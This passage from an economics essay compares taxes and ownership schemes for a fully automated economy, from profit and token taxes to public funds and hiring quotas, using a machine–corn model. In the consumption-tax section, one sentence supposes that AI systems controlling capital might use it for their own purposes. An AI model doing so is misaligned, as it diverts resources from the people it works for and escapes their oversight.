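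The limit is much lower if one country acts alone. Suppose it taxes profits at 50%, while owners abroad earn 100% tax-free and machines sell for 1.67 bushels everywhere. Owners will keep machines in the country only if they earn 200% before tax. No shop that makes machines without people can earn that much. A shop that employs people would spend 3 × 0.25 × 1.67 = 1.25 bushels on machines, leaving 0.42 bushels for half a worker. The highest wage would fall from 1.67 to 0.83 bushels, so the standard objection would hold again.

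Capital would also move between countries faster than it does today, even though existing factories cannot move. Suppose an investor has 36 machines in each of two countries and puts all new machines in the one with lower taxes. At a profit rate of 100%, that country has 108 machines after one period and the other still has 36. At 5% a year, the first country would need more than eight years to have twice as many as the second.

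For this reason, Trammell and Patel propose a tax on capital that is global as well as progressive. They expect this to be harder to agree on than it would be now. Factories today need workers nearby, often with particular skills, but automated factories could go almost anywhere, including international waters and space. A tax haven that attracted them might soon outgrow the countries trying to impose sanctions on it. Their main hope is that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

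Trammell and Patel want higher tax rates on larger fortunes because a flat tax only slows the concentration of ownership. In the earlier example, two people started with 36 machines each, and one reinvested half of their profits while the other reinvested all of theirs. After ten periods, the second owned 95% of the machines. With a flat 50% profit tax, the second would still own 86%. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances. People seem to care less about their heirs' wealth than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they did not live long enough to spend. An inheritance tax should therefore reduce saving by less than a tax on living owners would.

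### Taxes on consumption

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would rely first on consumption taxes. A profit tax discourages owners from saving because it lowers the return on their savings. A consumption tax with a constant rate leaves that return unchanged, since it takes the same share of spending now or later. In their model, replacing any profit tax with a suitable consumption tax could make some people better off and nobody worse off.

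A 100% consumption tax doubles what people pay for corn. The table compares this tax with a 50% profit tax when owners have 72 machines and nobody works.

| Share of after-tax income that owners reinvest | Profit tax: revenue (bushels) | Profit tax: growth | Consumption tax: revenue (bushels) | Consumption tax: growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0% | 60 | 0% |
| Half | 60 | 25% | 30 | 50% |
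| All | 60 | 50% | 0 | 100% |

Owners who reinvest only postpone the consumption tax, and they will pay more later if they ever consume. Korinek and Lockwood show that a permanent 100% consumption tax is equivalent to a one-time levy of half of all existing wealth plus a 50% tax on any wages. In this example, the levy would take 36 of the 72 machines.

People who still work pay the tax too. A wage of 1.67 bushels would buy only 0.83 bushels, and whether workers gained overall would depend on how the government used the revenue. Tabarrok's version protects workers by cutting wage taxes, which helps only people who earn wages.

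The last row of the table is a bigger problem because owners who accumulate wealth for its own sake might never consume much of it, and AI systems that controlled capital might use it for their own purposes. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax capital directly. They compare deciding how much to tax to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their basic model, the best annual tax rate on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at about 4%. With a different assumption about how willing people are to wait, the best tax rate rises to about 11%.

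Such low rates can make sense because they let the stock of machines grow faster. Suppose a stock of 100 machines doubles each period, and whatever the government does not take is reinvested. In the first period, a harvest of 4% of the doubled stock yields 8 machines, while a 50% profit tax yields 50. But the stock then grows by 92% a period under the harvest and 50% under the tax, and from the ninth period the harvest yields more. People who need food now may not want to wait that long, and if land or energy ran short first, the larger harvests might never come.

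### Robots, computing and tokens

A tax on machines can raise wages if it applies only where nobody works. Let the government charge a fifth of a machine's price for every machine that a firm uses up without employing people. Making a machine then costs

1 = 0.5 × (1 + r + 0.2)

as a share of its price, so the profit rate falls from 100% to 80%. Using a machine for a period still costs 3.33 bushels where nobody works, but 3.00 where people do. A machine shop that employs people spends 0.75 bushels on machines for each one it makes, and since a machine sells for 1.67, it can pay up to 0.92 for half a worker. The highest wage rises to 1.83 bushels, slightly more than before automation. Owners pay through a lower profit rate, and they make new machines more slowly.

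If the government taxed every machine instead, shops with workers would pay the tax too, and the highest wage would stay at 1.67 bushels. Such a robot tax is in effect a profit tax. To help workers directly, officials have to distinguish machines that replace people from machines that people use, but scholars cited in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) doubt that officials can define robots well enough to tax them. South Korea's policy, often called the first robot tax, avoided having to define robots by changing a tax credit for investment in automation.

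Economists mostly defend robot taxes as a temporary measure. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) summarises research finding that a robot tax can be worthwhile as long as displaced workers cannot easily change jobs. It also describes a study that favours subsidies when automation is new and a tax later, once machines are cheaper and inequality is greater. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka find that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider manual jobs. These arguments belong mainly to marginal productivity theory, because they weigh lost output against help for particular groups of workers.

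A robot tax also differs from a profit tax in its effect on the decision to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a profit tax leaves the number of automated tasks in their model unchanged, since halving the profit from every choice does not alter which choice is most profitable. A charge on each automated task does alter which choice is most profitable. But the more a robot tax deters automation, the less money it raises. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) presents a model in which a tax high enough to stop automation collects nothing. Who benefits from a lower tax depends on how the government returns the revenue.

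Many American proposals from 2026 would tax the use of AI models instead. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge by the token. Wossnig lists several versions:

- The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token.
- Mallory McMorrow, while running for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a token tax to pay for a workforce fund.
- Gabriel Weinberg, of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggested adding 10% to token charges, with the money reserved for displaced workers.
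- Amodei suggested a levy of 3% on revenue from using models.
- Senator Elizabeth Warren argued for a tax on the energy that data centres use.

A fixed charge per token is the weakest of these. Companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. Token prices have also fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so a charge that was modest one year could be many times the price the next. Charging a percentage of revenue avoids both problems, but an American tax on American developers could still drive customers to foreign competitors. Korinek and Lockwood would apply such taxes only to final users, like sales taxes, because taxing AI that firms use in production makes everything they produce more expensive.

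Researchers disagree about how much a token tax could raise in the long run. Growiec and colleagues expect it to become almost irrelevant, since software is easy to copy and most income would go to owners of scarcer computers and robots. Wossnig assumes that developers keep collecting a licence fee worth an eighth of output. Both could be right, Growiec and colleagues if competition pushes the fee down and Wossnig if market power keeps it up. Wossnig finds that ordinary taxes on profits, robots or computing largely miss licence fees paid abroad. A country that imports its AI would have to tax foreign developers' local revenue, or the licence fees as they leave the country.

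Countries could also cap the production of robots and computing power, auction tradable permits and pay the revenue to citizens. Growiec and colleagues describe this plan, which comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the machine–corn economy, it has the same effect as a shortage of sites for machine shops, except that the state collects the rent. If permits cost 25% of a machine's price, the profit rate falls from 100% to 50%, and the state receives 40 of the 120 bushels. The highest wage stays at 1.67 bushels if shops need a permit whether or not they employ people.

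### Land and other rents

When farmland ran short in the machine–corn economy, landowners received 96 bushels in rent and machine owners received 24 bushels. A 50% tax on the rent raises 48 bushels. The price of corn does not change, because it still has to cover the cost of indoor farming. Landowners cannot reduce the amount of land or charge farmers more, since farmers already pay as much as the land saves them. The profit rate stays at 100%, and the highest wage is still one machine, worth 0.33 bushels. If the government took the whole rent and divided it among the 50 people without machines, each would get 1.92 bushels, more than the old wage.

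Sraffa's theory and marginal productivity theory support a tax on land rent equally, and Ricardo's theory of rent is enough to justify it. How much the tax would raise depends on how scarce land is. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive at most about 5% of world income, so even taxing away all of their rents would do little to reduce inequality for now. They expect this share to rise towards 100% eventually if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Tax officials would also have to separate the value of land from the value of improvements such as drains and barns.

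Landowners may already pay part of a profit tax. If the number of sites limits the number of machines, machine owners bid for sites until their return falls to 5%. Under a new 50% profit tax, they need 10% before tax to keep 5% after it, so they bid less for sites and landowners receive less rent.

| | Landowners (bushels) | Machine owners after tax (bushels) | Tax revenue (bushels) |
|---|---|---|---|
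| No tax | 108.6 | 11.4 | 0 |
| 50% profit tax | 98.2 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

Landowners bear about 95% of the tax, although the government does not collect it from them. They now take the place of workers in the standard argument, because their income depends on how much owners of capital can afford to pay them.

Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents from radio frequencies, satellite orbits, rare minerals and unique collections of data. They apply the same reasoning to monopoly profits, but warn against taxing a return that investors needed to justify an earlier risk. A tax on Nvidia's income, for example, would do little harm if it fell on profits from market power, but could discourage new chip factories if it fell on the temporary gains that pay for them. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* models an AI monopoly whose profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it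 replaces. A tax on those profits therefore raises too little to compensate the workers at first, but raises enough later.

### Public funds and widely held shares

A public wealth fund that owns 36 of the 72 machines receives 60 bushels a period, as much as a 50% profit tax would raise. Private owners still keep their full return of 100%, so the fund does not reduce their incentive to save.

The hard part is getting the machines. The government could seize them, but owners might then expect it to do so again and stop building. It could buy them for 60 bushels, which the machines would earn back in one period, but it would have to raise that sum first. Starting early with a small fund is cheaper. A fund that owned one machine in 72 and reinvested all its profits, while private owners reinvested half of theirs, would own a fifth of all machines after ten periods. If private owners also reinvested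 all their profits, the fund's share would not grow.

Korinek and Lockwood value such funds as insurance. If AI disappoints, the fund earns little, but people still have wages. If AI replaces workers, the fund's income rises just as revenue from wage taxes disappears. In Wossnig's simulations, governments that tax enough to run surpluses build up a fund of this kind. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* discusses work by the legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who suggest that AI companies pay tax in shares instead of money. Some companies might also voluntarily adopt a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any exceptional profits.

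The shares could also belong to individuals, an idea known as universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Mark Garman in which large firms transfer part of their market value to a fund that gives everyone equal shares. Each firm's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so it would gain nothing by moving its headquarters.

Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, or a basic income paid from taxes on capital, because both give people a claim on the income that grows fastest under full automation. They would not let people sell their shares. A person who sold an equal share of the 72 machines, or 1.2 machines, would receive 2 bushels once and lose 2 bushels every period afterwards. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, as they already do with pensions.

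The case for shared ownership depends very little on which theory is right. Whoever owns the machines receives the profits, whether those profits come from surplus labour, from prices that let industries replace their inputs, or from marginal products.

### Public ownership and payment by the hour

If the state owned all 72 machines, it could give each of the 60 people 2 bushels a period. A 100% profit tax that paid for a basic income would divide the harvest the same way, but private owners would still control the machines and have no reason to build more. Trammell and Patel note that public ownership does not require central planning, since AI managers could run competing firms and respond to prices. Their main reason for keeping private property is political. If many people own machines, no single body controls everything that everyone depends on.

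In his *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), Marx also proposed a way to divide goods under common ownership. In an early stage of communism, workers would receive certificates for the hours they had worked, after deductions for investment and public needs, and exchange them for goods that took the same number of hours to make.

Before automation, this scheme would work in the machine–corn economy. If we ignore the deductions, 50 workers receive 50 certificates, and since a bushel contains 0.42 units of labour, 120 bushels cost 50 certificates. After the farms automate, only 24 people work. A bushel now contains 0.2 units of labour, so they can buy the whole harvest with their 24 certificates, 5 bushels each, and the other 26 people get nothing. Under full automation, nobody has certificates and corn costs none, so the scheme no longer determines who gets the corn.

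In the same text, Marx argued that how a society divides consumer goods follows from who owns the means of production. This claim does not depend on labour values. If machines do all the work and ten people own them all, the other 50 receive nothing, whereas they would receive 2 bushels each if all 60 people owned equal shares of the same machines. Marx expected a later stage of communism to replace payment by the hour with distribution according to need.

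### Wage subsidies and hiring quotas

Some proposals, such as wage subsidies, are meant to keep people in work. Firms in the automated machine–corn economy will pay at most 1.67 bushels, so a subsidy of 0.15 bushels would bring the wage back to 1.82. Workers get the whole subsidy if machine shops compete to hire them. If many unemployed people compete for a few jobs, employers can lower the wages they pay and keep some of the subsidy.

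Subsidies become more expensive as machines improve. When making a machine took 0.4 machines instead of 0.5, the highest wage fell to 1 bushel. When it took 0.3, the highest wage was the 0.67 bushels a worker could earn on a farm, since machine shops would pay at most 0.33. Keeping workers at 1.82 bushels would take a subsidy of 0.82 bushels in the first case and 1.15 in the second. In the second case, almost two thirds of workers' pay would come from taxpayers, who could give people the money without making them work. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs which concludes that governments should tie payments to work only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as social contact or a structure to their day.

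D'Orlando argues that a basic income cannot make up for the psychological costs of unemployment, and that people living on it would envy those with jobs or robots. He prefers to combine a basic income with shorter working hours and quotas that oblige firms to employ people. Firms could trade these quotas, as they trade pollution permits in some countries. A company that can employ people cheaply would hire more than its quota and sell the excess to one that can't.

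He also shows how to include quotas in Sraffa's equations, by giving each industry some human workers alongside its robots. To see the effect, let the law require machine shops to make half of their machines with people. An average machine then takes 0.375 machines and 0.25 workers, so its price is

p = 0.375 × 3.33 + 0.25w

At a wage of 1.67 bushels, the profit rate is still 100%. At 2.50 bushels, it falls to 78%, but shops can no longer respond by dismissing everyone, because the law has made workers necessary again. This removes the old ceiling on wages. Owners pay for any rise in wages, and bargaining again determines how much.

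A quota in this form would also limit growth. With 50 workers, the shops could make at most 200 machines a period, however many machines they already had. A quota that required a fixed number of jobs would avoid this, but those jobs would become a smaller part of the economy as it grew.

### Could people keep what they were given?

D'Orlando warns that people may be unable to defend their gains once employers no longer need them, and this applies to almost all these proposals. A basic income or common ownership of firms lets people live without working, but people who don't work can't strike to put pressure on owners. He therefore thinks mass poverty is possible.

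Some of these proposals would be easier to undo than others. Growiec and colleagues expect owners who pay for a basic income to lobby for it to grow more slowly than their profits, and a legislature could let this happen by not raising the payment. Taking shares from millions of people would require a more visible decision. Quotas would let people strike again, since machine shops could not legally operate without human workers, but only while the law remained in force. None of these proposals protects people from a government that ignores the law or no longer needs their consent. But these differences suggest setting up shared ownership while most people still earn wages, which is also when Korinek and Lockwood would start.

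The table sets out who finally pays for each proposal under full automation, and how far each theory supports it.

| Proposal | Who finally pays | Labour theory of value | Sraffa's theory | Marginal productivity theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Whoever pays the tax behind it | Explains the source of the money only while people work | May raise wages, up to the cost of machines | No gain in wages if machines can replace everyone |
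| Profit tax | Machine owners, or landowners if sites are scarce | A tax on surplus value, which disappears with the workers | Supports it if owners still make machines without people | Same condition; otherwise workers pay much of it |
| Consumption tax | Everyone who consumes, including workers | No separate case | No separate case | Strong support if owners eventually consume their wealth |
| Tax on machines used without people | Machine owners, through a lower profit rate | No separate case | Raises the ceiling on wages | Supports it mainly during the transition |
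| Tax on land rent | Landowners | A tax on surplus value, which disappears with the workers | Strong support | Strong support |
| Public funds and shares for everyone | Whoever gives up the shares or pays for them | Marx's point about ownership supports it | Compatible, since prices do not depend on who owns the machines | Supports it, especially as insurance |
| Public ownership | Former owners, unless the state compensates them | Marx's point about ownership supports it; payment by the hour fails | Compatible, for the same reason | Compatible if managers still respond to prices |
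| Wage subsidies | Taxpayers | No case once machines do all the work | Bargaining decides how much workers keep | Workers keep all of it if firms compete for them |
| Hiring quotas | Machine owners | Keeps some surplus labour in existence | Makes wages depend on bargaining again | Opposes it, unless work has benefits that people overlook |
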